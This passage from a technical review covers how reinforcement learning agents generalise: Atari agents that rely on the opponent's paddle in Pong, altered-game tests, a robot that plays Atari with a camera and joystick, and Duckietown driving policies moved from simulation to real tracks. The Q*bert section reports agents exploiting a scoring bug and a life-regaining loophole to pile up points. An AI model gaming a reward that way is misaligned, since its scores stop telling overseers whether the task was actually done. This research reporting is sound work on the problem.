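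The researchers read the decisions of their agent, which receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It calculates quantities such as the distance between two objects, then picks its move with a decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between that paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

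The researchers also tested image-based agents, because finding the shortcut in a readable tree does not prove that ordinary neural networks use it too. They first made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, and the agents' scores fell to roughly the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

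Making the opponent invisible also makes the picture unfamiliar, which might confuse a network whatever it had learned to follow. The version with a resting opponent avoids most of this problem. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, the software overwrites the opponent's position with its previous value, so the paddle looks normal but stands still. The ball behaves as before. The original agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in this version. A PPO agent trained against the resting opponent scored 18.1, so the game can be won without using the opponent's movement as a cue.

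These tests are strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. The researchers also corrected the fault in their readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The agent then played well in both the ordinary game and the version with an invisible opponent.

### Simpler games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with six types of image-based agent and 17 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as many as the agents in the previous table, and with sticky actions at the usual 25%, but neither prevented the failures. The table shows scores in the original and altered games for three of the six agents.

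| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent rests after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

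The two Breakout rows show that which object is changed matters as much as how it is changed. New brick colours had little effect on DQN and PPO, but a red paddle and ball reduced their scores to almost nothing. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, kept most of its Pong score, so agents don't inevitably learn the paddle shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method makes it more robust, but they did not isolate the cause. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that they also tested with people.

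That comparison with people was much larger than the one in 2024, with about 130 participants (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Blüml and colleagues measured the change as

change = [(A − R_A) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

where A and O are a player's scores in the altered and original games, and R_A and R_O are the scores of random play in each. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a change of −87%. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the alteration adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

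Three features of the study exaggerate the contrast between people and agents. The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often a small change makes an agent fail. The human players tried the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not. Some alterations, such as the one to Kangaroo, also removed the enemies from which an agent had earned its points. None of this explains the results for Pong or for Breakout with a red ball, where scores fell sharply even though the task stayed the same.

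Agents that work from lists of objects did better. The decision-tree agents' performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, and colour changes hardly affected them. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so an agent given a list of objects can still rely on the wrong ones.

### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents for this and seven other games with an evolution strategy. The method makes 798 slightly different copies of a network by adding random noise to its weights, plays a game with each, combines the best 50 into a new network, and repeats.

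One of the resulting agents finished the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, without the game moving on to the next level. The same network triggered this bug in only 8 of 30 runs, which differed only in the random idle actions at the start. The average score was 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, so it is not typical of either the runs that triggered the bug or those that didn't. Machado and colleagues had already warned that random starts don't stop an agent from exploiting a bug in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence.

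Another agent found a loophole that doesn't depend on this bug. It jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

The blinking-platform bug seems to be in the Atari game itself, not the emulator. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player reports reproducing it on a real console, and another recalls encountering it years earlier. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that the exploit would also work on real hardware. It might not work in other versions of the game. A developer of the arcade original doubted that the same thing would happen there, according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*.

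Training can therefore expose faults that nobody knew were there. In Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert*, the researchers say they don't know exactly what triggers the bug. They suggest it may require moves that look wasteful at first, which ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to avoid. If so, a simulator that has produced sensible policies under one training method could still contain a fault that another method would exploit.

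### Is an altered game a fair test?

An obvious objection to these tests is that the agents never trained on the altered games. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so an agent can score about as well by tracking either one. People, by contrast, already know that a ball is still a ball when it turns red. Foley and colleagues partly accept this objection, arguing that it is reasonable for an agent to fit its training environment as closely as possible if it will only ever run there.

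This objection is a good defence of the agents, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to deploy a policy. A robot will meet new lighting, new places and unfamiliar behaviour without being retrained for each, and a crash is just as harmful if the training data made it unavoidable. The objection is reasonable for alterations that would never occur in deployment, so each alteration needs judging separately.

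Several of these alterations have close counterparts on a road. Recolouring the cars in Freeway is like meeting vehicles in unfamiliar colours, although real changes in light affect the whole image, not just one object. A new Ms. Pac-Man maze is like a new town. The resting Pong opponent and the cars that all move at one speed are like road users who behave differently from the simulated ones. The one-armed boxer resembles a robot with a failed motor. People also did worse with one arm, so the agent's drop in performance isn't evidence that it learned a shortcut, but a safety tester would still want to know about it.

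The versions of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong without dangers are much less realistic. They remove hazards and sources of points together, whereas a driver still has a destination when the road is empty. An opponent that is invisible but still returns the ball could at most represent a road user that the camera misses. This change helps show what an agent relies on, but provides little evidence of how often that reliance would cause trouble. Memory edits also don't reproduce the blur and delay of a physical camera and joystick.

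Even when an alteration is realistic, the test measures only the change in score. When all the cars in Freeway are the same colour, the agent makes fewer crossings, but the score doesn't show whether cars hit it more often or it waits longer at the kerb.

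## Atari played by a robot with a camera and a joystick

In all the tests so far, even those with altered games, the emulator gave the agent a perfect image and paused until the agent chose an action. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead watches the game through a camera and plays it by moving a real joystick with motors, and the game keeps running while the agent decides.

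### From the screen to the joystick

The system costs less than $1,000 to build. Each pass around the loop has four steps.

1. A small computer, a Raspberry Pi 5, runs ALE and shows the game on a 5-inch screen at 60 frames a second.
2. A webcam films the screen at 30 frames a second. Square markers in the corners let the software find the game picture and straighten it, and two more markers signal the reward.
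3. On a desktop computer, the agent's network chooses one of the 18 joystick actions.
4. Three servos (motors that turn to a commanded position) move an unmodified Atari joystick and press its button. The Raspberry Pi reads the joystick's wires and passes the action to the game.

The game's rules, scoring and opponents are the same as in the emulator. If an agent plays worse with the robot than in ordinary emulation, the cause must be the camera image, joystick movement, timing or worn parts. Most comparisons between a simulator and a robot can't isolate these causes, because the simulated world also differs from the real one.

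### A game that does not wait

In ordinary ALE experiments, the game pauses while the agent chooses an action, but when a robot plays, the game keeps running. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that a delay does no harm if nothing changes between the observation and the action, but in most Atari games something is always moving.

To measure the delay, Javed and colleagues displayed a marker that stood for a joystick position, and timed how long the robot took to put the joystick there. They averaged 30 trials for each movement. The fastest movements took about 125 milliseconds, but most took about 165, which in game frames is

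0.165 s × 60 frames per second ≈ 10 frames

The 165-millisecond delay excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action. It is about 30 times the average delay that sticky actions cause, so an agent that copes with sticky actions may still fail on the robot. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.3 metres in 165 milliseconds.

A policy trained without delay treats a picture from ten frames ago as current. If a ball moves two pixels per frame, it is already 20 pixels from its position in that picture, an eighth of the screen's width. The closed loop makes this worse. Suppose the paddle is below the ball and the policy pushes the joystick up. When the paddle draws level with the ball, the policy's response takes ten frames to arrive, so the paddle keeps rising. The policy then brings it back down and overshoots again.

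Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, use a very small example to show what delay costs. A world has two states and switches between them with probability p at each step, where p is at least 0.5. In each state, one of two actions earns a point. If actions take effect m steps late, the best fixed rule for choosing an action from the current state earns a point on this share of steps:

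(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

For p = 0.9, the share is 100% with no delay, 90% with a delay of one step and 55% with a delay of ten, which is hardly better than guessing. When p = 1, the world is perfectly predictable, so delay does not reduce the share as long as the policy accounts for it.

A policy trained without delay acts as if the state it observes is still current. With p = 0.9 and a one-step delay, it is right only 10% of the time, because the state has usually changed by the time it acts. Training with the delay would raise this to 90%. The remaining errors come from the world's unpredictability, which training can't remove.

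### How simulated agents cope with delay

A few lines of code can simulate latency without a robot by holding each action in a queue before the emulator receives it. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) did this with IMPALA on six Atari games, using delays of up to 333 milliseconds. The agents trained with the delay and observed the queue of pending actions, but their scores still fell significantly in five of the games. Results in Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

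John Carmack, who co-wrote *Physical Atari*, made the stronger claim in a 2025 talk that many of the best modern agents "fall apart" as latency rises. Most older agents that learn without a model of the game lose performance fairly gradually, according to Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). He blames the modern agents' prediction models, which are built on the assumption that each action takes effect immediately. Under delay, the next image shows the result of an earlier action, so the model links that image to the wrong action. The notes give no scores for this comparison, so it is an experienced developer's report and not a published experiment.

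Published evidence points the same way. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) tests EfficientZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and needs little training data. It compares the ordinary version with one that uses its model to predict the state in which its action will take effect. The table shows average scores for six of the paper's 15 games under a constant delay.

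| Game | Ignores delay, 5 steps | Predicts ahead, 5 steps | Ignores delay, 15 steps | Predicts ahead, 15 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | 235 | 1,057 | 209 | 675 |
| Asterix | 348 | 10,758 | 244 | 1,161 |
| Boxing | −4.5 | 2.0 | −5.2 | −3.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 520 | 1,091 | 386 | 935 |
| Q\*bert | 323 | 13,086 | 214 | 3,242 |
| Time Pilot | 1,877 | 2,049 | 2,264 | 2,584 |

If each step lasts the usual four frames, a five-step delay lasts a third of a second, about twice the robot's response time. The ordinary version did poorly even though it had trained with the delay, and a policy that is first exposed to the delay in deployment has had no chance to adapt to it.

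The losses differ greatly between games. Predicting ahead multiplied the score by 40 in Q\*bert but made little difference in Time Pilot. The software also told the improved agent the length of the delay at every step, information a robot may not have. Carmack accepts in his notes that giving an agent's model a matching delay would recover much of the lost performance, but he considers this a way of avoiding the problem, since the real world may differ from a simulator in other ways that nobody has thought to program.

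### Learning six games on the robot

The agent in *Physical Atari* learned from scratch on the robot, using a variant of DQN, with no policy carried over from the emulator. Its network received the camera image and a running summary of the agent's recent actions. The summary helps the network account for commands that have not yet reached the game. There were usually two or three of these, because the agent chose an action 15 times a second.

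Javed and colleagues ran the agent for five and a half hours on each of six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They repeated each experiment four or five times with the same settings. The agent improved in every game, and the results were consistent between runs. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

Each run covered about 1.2 million game frames, or 0.6% of the 200 million used to train many agents in emulators. The results are hard to compare with ordinary Atari scores because the paper reports average reward per step. The markers beside the game can signal only −1, 0 or 1, so a large reward counts the same as a small one. The average also includes the poor play at the start of training.

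Pong is the easiest game to interpret because each point is worth 1 or −1. Javed and colleagues plot an average that stays below zero, so the agent lost more points than it won over all of training. For policies tested after six hours of training, the chart's scale reaches 0.0059 per step, which is a net gain of about 11 points a minute at 30 steps a second. The trained policy was therefore probably beating the built-in opponent.

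### Moving a policy to an identical robot

The second experiment tested how well a policy performs after a small change of hardware. Javed and colleagues trained policies on the same six games for six hours and then stopped the learning. They ran each policy on the robot and joystick it had trained with, and again on a different pair built to the same design.

Every policy did worse on the other robot, and the drop was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but consistently missed the ball narrowly. Small differences between the robots could easily cause these misses. Pushing the joystick to the right turns a servo by only about 7 degrees, and the researchers set the servo positions by hand for each robot.

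If changing robots made no difference on average and the games were independent tests, all six would get worse in only 1 of 64 experiments (0.5^6). The games are not independent if they share the same hardware. If the second robot was slower, for example, any policy would do worse on it, wherever it had trained. Training policies on each robot and testing them on the other would show whether the drop came from the second robot itself or from moving policies to a robot they had not trained on, but the paper does not describe such a comparison.

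In a further experiment with Pong and Kangaroo, the researchers let the agent continue learning after the swap, and its performance recovered. Although there were only two or three runs per game, this suggests that the policy had adapted to the particular robot it trained on, and makes it less likely that the replacement robot was simply worse.

The paper therefore shows that a policy can perform worse when it is moved from one physical system to a nearly identical one. It doesn't measure the loss from moving a policy from the emulator to the robot, because no policy was trained in the emulator. Javed and colleagues expect that loss to be larger and propose measuring it in future work.

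### A policy trained with a simulated joystick

*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an undated page for a personal, hobby-scale project, describes a Pong policy trained in an emulator and then run on a Stretch 3, a general-purpose robot that moved an arcade joystick with its arm. The delay was about 300 milliseconds, nearly twice that of *Physical Atari*.

The developer found that a queue of delayed actions was an unrealistic model of the arm. In a queue, "down" can immediately follow "up", only later than the agent intended. A real joystick has to pass through the centre, where the game receives no direction. The simulator therefore held the old position for a few frames, then the neutral position, and then applied the new action. To vary these times realistically, the developer measured about 1,100 movements of the robot and drew the delays from a distribution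 fitted to them.

| Delay during training | Training steps | Final Pong score (maximum 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 million | about 20 |
| Constant | 50 million | about 18 |
| Random, based on measurements | 500 million | about 14 |

The policy trained with a constant delay scored higher in the simulator, with 18 points, but performed poorly on the robot, where the policy trained with random delays won. The winning policy had found a position from which it hardly needed to move, so its success may be a poor guide to games that require frequent, precise movements. The page gives no scores from the robot and describes a single project, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the expected effect of domain randomisation.

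Training with random delays doesn't always produce a robust policy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained agents with delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with only the longer half of that range. One agent, which simply received a stack of recent observations, did much worse, even though every delay in the test had occurred in training.

At 30 steps a second, 500 million steps would take more than six months on a physical robot. The simulator made this amount of practice possible, but only after the developer had measured the real arm. Learning directly on the robot needs no model of the arm, and the agent in *Physical Atari* made progress within hours. The two projects used different robots and algorithms, so they don't show which approach is more efficient.

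### Worn gears, broken horns and the high-current reflex

The first versions of the joystick robot wore out, a problem an emulator doesn't have. Javed and colleagues describe a series of failures, each of which led to a design change.

- Screws came loose after long use, so the team secured them with a thread-locking compound.
- The plastic gears inside the servos wore out. The team bought more expensive servos with metal gears.
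- A plastic horn, the part that connects a servo to the arm it moves, broke on one robot. Metal horns replaced them all.
- The joystick itself wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble.

The researchers traced the joystick's wear to the servos' factory settings, which made the servos move in jerks. They changed the settings so that a servo pushed less abruptly at first and built up force if it had not reached its target. This was gentler on the joystick, but it also meant that when something held a servo back, the force kept building until the current spiked and the servo needed a manual restart.

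The solution was a "high-current reflex", a short program that constantly checks the current in each servo. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the program sets the servo's target to its present position and switches off its torque for one millisecond. The robots then ran for weeks with the same joystick and no significant wear.

By the same arithmetic as for the clean laps, 145 hours without an intervention are still compatible with an average of one every 48 hours (145/3). The longer runs would support a tighter upper limit on the intervention rate, but the paper doesn't give their total length. The published version credits two people with finding a weak spot in a part that had repeatedly broken, so the clean record applies to the improved design.

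The reflex overrides the policy's command, as a shield does, but unlike the bounded-prescience shield it needs no copy of the world and doesn't look ahead, so it can act immediately. It works because briefly switching off a joystick motor is always safe. A car would need a different fallback, because cutting power to the steering in the middle of a bend can be dangerous. The reflex also protects only the hardware, so the agent can still lose lives in the game as often as before.

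Wear also limits how long a test result remains valid. If two new robots differ enough to spoil a game of Pong, wear may eventually change a single robot just as much. A policy that passed its tests on new gears would then need retesting.

### The case for learning on the device

Javed and colleagues conclude from their results that adapting on the device is important. An agent that learns on its own robot needs no simulator or human demonstrations, and it trains with the robot's actual delays and quirks. If it keeps learning, it can also adjust as the parts wear.

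The robot swap partly supports this argument, since it shows that further learning can repair a loss, but it does not show that learning on each robot is the only remedy. Training one policy on several robots, or calibrating the servos more precisely, might also have prevented the loss. The experiments did not compare these options.

Learning by trial also requires the machine to make mistakes. The Atari agent chose a random action about once in 64 decisions, or roughly every four seconds. In a car, one such command would last a fifteenth of a second, in which the car would travel just under a metre at 50 kilometres an hour. That might be harmless on an empty road. The early policy is more dangerous because it has not yet learned what to avoid and so chooses badly again and again. In Pong these choices lose points, but a car would have to crash, or come close to it, before it could learn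 from the reward to avoid crashing.

Continued learning also creates a problem for testing. Carmack points out in his talk notes that every update to a network's weights changes its output for every observation, if only slightly. The exhaustive check of 43 safety rules covered fixed networks, so a single update would have made its results out of date. An operator who lets a car learn after approval is running a policy that nobody has tested in exactly that form.

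Offline reinforcement learning avoids live trials by training on a fixed set of recorded data. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) gives safety as one reason to use it in fields such as robotics and healthcare. The paper's method aims to learn policies that tolerate delay, using recordings made without delay. Carmack objects that an agent trained offline never gets to test its predictions. As a compromise, some methods train on recordings first and then briefly on the real system.

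The joystick robot is well suited to unrestricted trial and error because its worst action can damage only cheap parts, and the reflex prevents most of that damage. A more dangerous machine would need limits that keep every exploratory action safe, even those of an untrained policy. Someone would have to establish those limits before learning began, so on-device learning can't replace other evidence of safety.

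## Duckiebots trained in simulation and driven on real tracks

The robot that played Atari games learned by trial and error on its own hardware. Several Duckietown teams instead trained a driving policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real Duckiebot with no further training (zero-shot transfer). Zilly and colleagues report that most finalists in the 2018 Duckietown contest found it difficult to move from simulation to the real town, although some hand-built controllers worked quite well there after calibration.

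Duckietown's *Simulation and Sim-to-real*, a short guide for users of the platform, describes two general ways to handle differences between the simulator and the real world. Developers can model the differences explicitly, or they can train a policy that tolerates them. Domain randomisation is one of the most popular ways to train such a policy.

### Training on many versions of the simulator

*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which works as follows.

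1. Choose the simulator settings to vary, such as lighting, road texture, camera angle or friction, and give each one a range.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a random value for every setting and build that version of the simulator.
3. Let the policy drive in it, and update the policy from the rewards.
4. Repeat with new values until training ends, then run the policy on the robot.

The hope is that the real world will amount to just one more variation. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the objective as

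J(θ) = E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, ξ for one combination of simulator settings, and p(ξ) for the distribution that supplies those settings. J(θ, ξ) is the expected sum of rewards under one combination. Training therefore maximises the expected reward averaged over all the versions of the simulator. Developers usually tune the distribution by hand, and Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, argue that this choice plays a major role in real-world performance.

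In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) conclude from a theoretical analysis that memory also matters. A single image doesn't show how slippery the floor is, but a policy can infer this from its recent observations and commands, and adjust.

### Rare conditions carry little weight

Because the objective is an average, a condition that occurs in 1% of training episodes has 1% of the weight. Suppose that 1% of episodes have a wet floor. A cautious policy earns 98 points on a dry floor and 90 on a wet one. A fast policy earns 100 on a dry floor and nothing on a wet one, because it always slides off the road. Their averages are:

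cautious: 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 90 = 97.9

fast: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99.0

Training therefore favours the policy that crashes on every wet floor. The cautious policy would score higher if wet floors made up more than about 2% of episodes, but the developer would have to think to include them. Conditions missing from the training distribution don't affect the score, so a policy learns to handle them only as a side effect of learning something else.

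Widening every range exposes the policy to very different dynamics, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns may make it overcautious and imprecise even on an ordinary robot. The same source recommends measuring the robot first and then randomising around whatever remains uncertain.

Giving bad outcomes extra weight may not work either. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compares planners on a simulated block-pushing task. The pessimistic planner often stalled and generally did worst, while the optimistic one did best. These planners chose actions by simulating ahead, so the result may not apply to learned driving policies.

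A policy can also break a safety limit even when every version of the simulator is very close to reality. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a small mathematical example in which the action with the highest reward meets the limit in training but slightly exceeds it in the real environment. Domain randomisation always selects that action. The example is artificial, but it shows that a policy that only just meets a limit in simulation has no margin for the reality gap.

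### The main experiments

Most of the evidence on lane following comes from five papers by two research groups. Three of them come from the same university in Budapest and share a co-author, so they are not fully independent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth, 2020) tested one policy trained with randomisation from many starting positions. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (Kalapos, Gór and colleagues, 2020) compared policies trained with and without randomisation. *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni, 2022) compared randomisation with a method that translates images.

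The other two papers come from Dresden. In *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer*, Li and Okhrin (2023) trained a policy to keep its lane while following another robot. Their companion study on lane following and overtaking, *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2023), compared three designs on several real tracks.

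| Study | What the policy receives | Actions | Training method | Transfer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almási and colleagues | Last five images, with lane colours separated | Left, right or straight | DQN | Randomisation and image filtering |
| Kalapos and colleagues | Last three images | Continuous steering | PPO | Randomisation |
| Lőrincz and colleagues | One image, or a code computed from it | Continuous speed and steering | Imitation | Randomisation or image translation |
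| Li and Okhrin, car following | Seven numbers, including lane position and spacing | Continuous speed and steering | PPO | Separate image processing |
| Li and Okhrin, overtaking | Eight numbers, including lane position | Continuous speed and steering | Soft actor-critic with memory | Separate image processing and added noise |

Soft actor-critic, in the last row, is another reinforcement learning algorithm. The next table gives the results. The studies used different measures and speeds, so results can be compared only within the same study.

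| Policy | Real runs | Simulated result | Real result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almási and colleagues | 50, up to 45 s each | 38 of 50 laps completed | 48 of 50 laps completed |
| Kalapos and colleagues, randomised | 6 | 60 s on the road, 15.5 m | 54 s, 15.6 m |
| Kalapos and colleagues, not randomised | 6 | 60 s, 15.0 m | 45 s, 11.4 m |
| Lőrincz and colleagues, randomised | 2, up to 60 s each | 15 s | 60 s, 20 tiles |
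| Lőrincz and colleagues, image translation | 2, up to 60 s each | Not reported | 60 s, 18.5 tiles |
| Lőrincz and colleagues, no transfer method | 2, up to 60 s each | 15 s | 1 s, 4.5 tiles |
| Li and Okhrin, car following | Video demonstration | 50 s of 50 | No count |
| Li and Okhrin, main design | 6 track set-ups | 60 s of 60 | Left the road 0 times |
| Li and Okhrin, raw images | 6 track set-ups | 60 s of 60 | Left the road 24 times |

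### What randomisation changed

Kalapos and colleagues compared two policies that performed almost equally well in the simulator. On the real track, the one trained with domain randomisation stayed on the road for nine seconds longer on average and drove about four metres further. The researchers ran each policy only six times and did not report the spread between runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

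Lőrincz and colleagues found a larger difference. Their policy without a transfer method failed almost immediately on the real track, although it had driven about 7% further than the randomised policy in the simulator. In both studies, results from the ordinary simulator did not show which policy would do worse in reality.

The failed policy reportedly covered 4.5 tiles in one second, while the successful policies took about three seconds per tile. The two numbers may have been swapped, since one tile in 4.5 seconds would be plausible, but the policy failed either way.

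Randomisation is not always essential. Kalapos and colleagues report that their policy trained without it drove reasonably well in good light with no distracting objects beside the road. Almási and colleagues used randomisation but did not test a policy without it, so other steps may have contributed as much to their success. They also do not list the settings they varied.

One of those steps cropped each image above the horizon, which removed most objects around the track. Another put the yellow and white lane markings into separate colour channels, which hid much of what remained. Almási and colleagues report that both steps helped the policy transfer. However, the steps could also hide a dark obstacle on the road, so filtering that makes lane following more reliable may also make collisions more likely.

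### Forty-eight laps out of fifty

The result from Almási and colleagues is the best-supported success of the group. Surprisingly, the policy did better on the real track, where it completed 48 of 50 laps, than on a simulated track with the same layout, where it completed 38. If the two sets of starting positions were comparable, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On two other simulated maps, the policy completed 49 and 41 laps out of 50.

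The real track was probably not easier to drive. The policy issued about 700 commands per real lap, compared with 2,500 in the simulator, so it had fewer chances to correct itself. It also had to handle varying network delays.

A difference in starting positions is one possible explanation. The researchers placed the robot at random, sometimes in the oncoming lane, and excluded only positions from which it could not return to the track. In two long simulated tests, a policy that completed one lap could also drive for 50,000 steps without leaving the track. This suggests that failures depended heavily on the starting position. The score of 48 out of 50 may therefore reflect recovery from awkward positions more than the risk on an ordinary lap.

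Almási and colleagues assumed that if a robot completes one lap, it will complete the next ones too. This is reasonable in a simulator where little changes between laps, but on a real track the light, battery and delays can change. Two failures in 50 starts give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the failure rate for similar starts.

### Translating real images

Image translation deals with differences in appearance between simulated and real images, so the simulator does not have to produce every kind of lighting or background. Lőrincz and colleagues used it in four steps.

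1. Collect images from the simulator and from real robots. The images do not have to show the same places, and nobody has to label them.
2. Train a network to turn both kinds of image into a shared code, from which it can redraw the scene in either style.
3. Train the driving policy in simulation, using these codes instead of images.
4. On the robot, convert each camera image into a code and pass it to the policy.

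The translation network was trained on 1,024 images from each source. The policy learned by imitating a hand-tuned controller that had access to the robot's exact position in the simulator. The best imitation method tested, DAgger, lets the partly trained policy drive, records the action the controller would take in every situation the policy reaches, and retrains on all the data so far. This supplies the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. The final data set had 163,840 examples, including 65,536 from the policy's own driving.

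Image translation and randomisation each kept the robot on the track for the full 60 seconds in two runs, one on the inner loop and one on the outer. A policy that leaves the road every 40 seconds on average could still drive for two minutes without a failure, so this test can't show which method is safer. The researchers also adjusted the driving speed for each policy to maximise its time on the road.

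Translating images between the real track and the simulator could create a hazard. When the network converted a real image into the simulator's style, it replaced the background above the horizon with blue sky. In the other direction, it replaced the sky with background objects. These changes do no harm in lane following, but the same network might also remove an unfamiliar object from the road, which the study did not test. Image translation also does not correct differences in friction or delay between the simulator and the real track.

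### Measurements instead of pictures

Li and Okhrin reduced the visual gap by giving the policy the robot's estimated position and angle in the lane instead of images. These estimates come from image processing like that in the original hand-built Duckietown pipeline. The researchers trained the policy on a simple circular map in Gazebo, a general-purpose robot simulator, then moved it to Gym-Duckietown for testing and finally to the real robot, changing only the image-processing settings for each move.

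They compared this design with two others. One replaced the image processing with a neural network that estimates the robot's position, and the other mapped raw images directly to commands. All three performed about equally well in Gym-Duckietown. The next table shows how often the robot left the real road under each design and needed a person to put it back.

| Real track | Image processing | Network estimates | Raw images |
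| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Different yellow | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wide lane (30 cm) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow lane (16 cm) | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Different yellow, wide lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different yellow, narrow lane | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The raw-image policy had trained with random lighting, background colours and image noise. It left the original track once, but left seven times after the lane's shade of yellow was changed. Li and Okhrin don't list lane colour among the randomised settings, so training may not have covered this change. The evidence is weak because the results of single runs also depend on chance. The policy with network estimates, for instance, made three errors on the original track and none with the new yellow.

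The main design drove for 18 minutes without leaving the road, assuming each set-up had one run of 180 seconds, the standard length in the study. It could still fail as often as once every six minutes on average. In separate tests with three robots of the same model, it left the road once.

Li and Okhrin also ran the main design on an older Duckiebot with a much slower computer and a delay of about 0.2 seconds, during which the robot moves 8 centimetres. The robot struggled in sharp turns but returned to the right lane. With the other two designs, it could not complete even the straights and a single curve. Image processing therefore made the policy far less sensitive to differences between platforms, but did not fully close the reality gap.

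### Distance and time are not harm

The real tests mostly measured how far or how long the robot drove, and a policy can do well on both while driving dangerously. In the test by Kalapos and colleagues, the policy trained with randomisation drove an average of 15.6 metres, with 7.0 in the correct lane and 8.6 in the oncoming lane. The policy trained without randomisation drove only 3.0 metres in the oncoming lane. They explain that the randomised policy drifted left in sharp turns and then returned, while the other policy usually made more serious mistakes. That judgement is reasonable for an empty track, but the drifting policy might cause more collisions in oncoming traffic.

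Li and Okhrin's simulation score has a similar weakness. It adds one point for each metre driven and subtracts 1.5 points for each second outside the permitted part of the road, such as in the wrong lane. On one map, their policy spent 0.70 seconds outside the permitted area in fast mode and 0.17 seconds in slow mode. The fast mode still scored higher, with 105.4 points against 88.2, because it drove about 19 metres further.

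Survival time also doesn't measure how severe a departure from the road is. A robot that rolls slowly onto the floor gets the same score as one that hits a wall at full speed after the same number of seconds. None of the five papers gives a collision rate for real driving, so none directly estimates harm.

### What the real tracks hardly tested

These experiments give fairly good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can stay on a real Duckietown track similar to the ones it trained on, but the tests were short. The largest, 50 runs by Almási and colleagues, lasted at most 37.5 minutes in total.

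The papers include little testing under unusual light. Almási and colleagues changed the number and position of the lamps in the room and saw no effect on the robot's performance, but they give no numbers. None of the papers describes a deliberate test with glare, a dirty lens or worn motors. The closest thing to a hardware fault was the older Duckiebot with its slow computer, on which two of the three designs failed.

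Other road users appeared only in simple roles. Kalapos and colleagues trained a separate policy to slow down behind another robot, but report only simulation results for it. Even there, the better version lasted 52 of 60 seconds on average. In Li and Okhrin's real car-following test, one robot followed another and stopped behind it, and the leader had a pattern of circles on its back to make it easy to detect.

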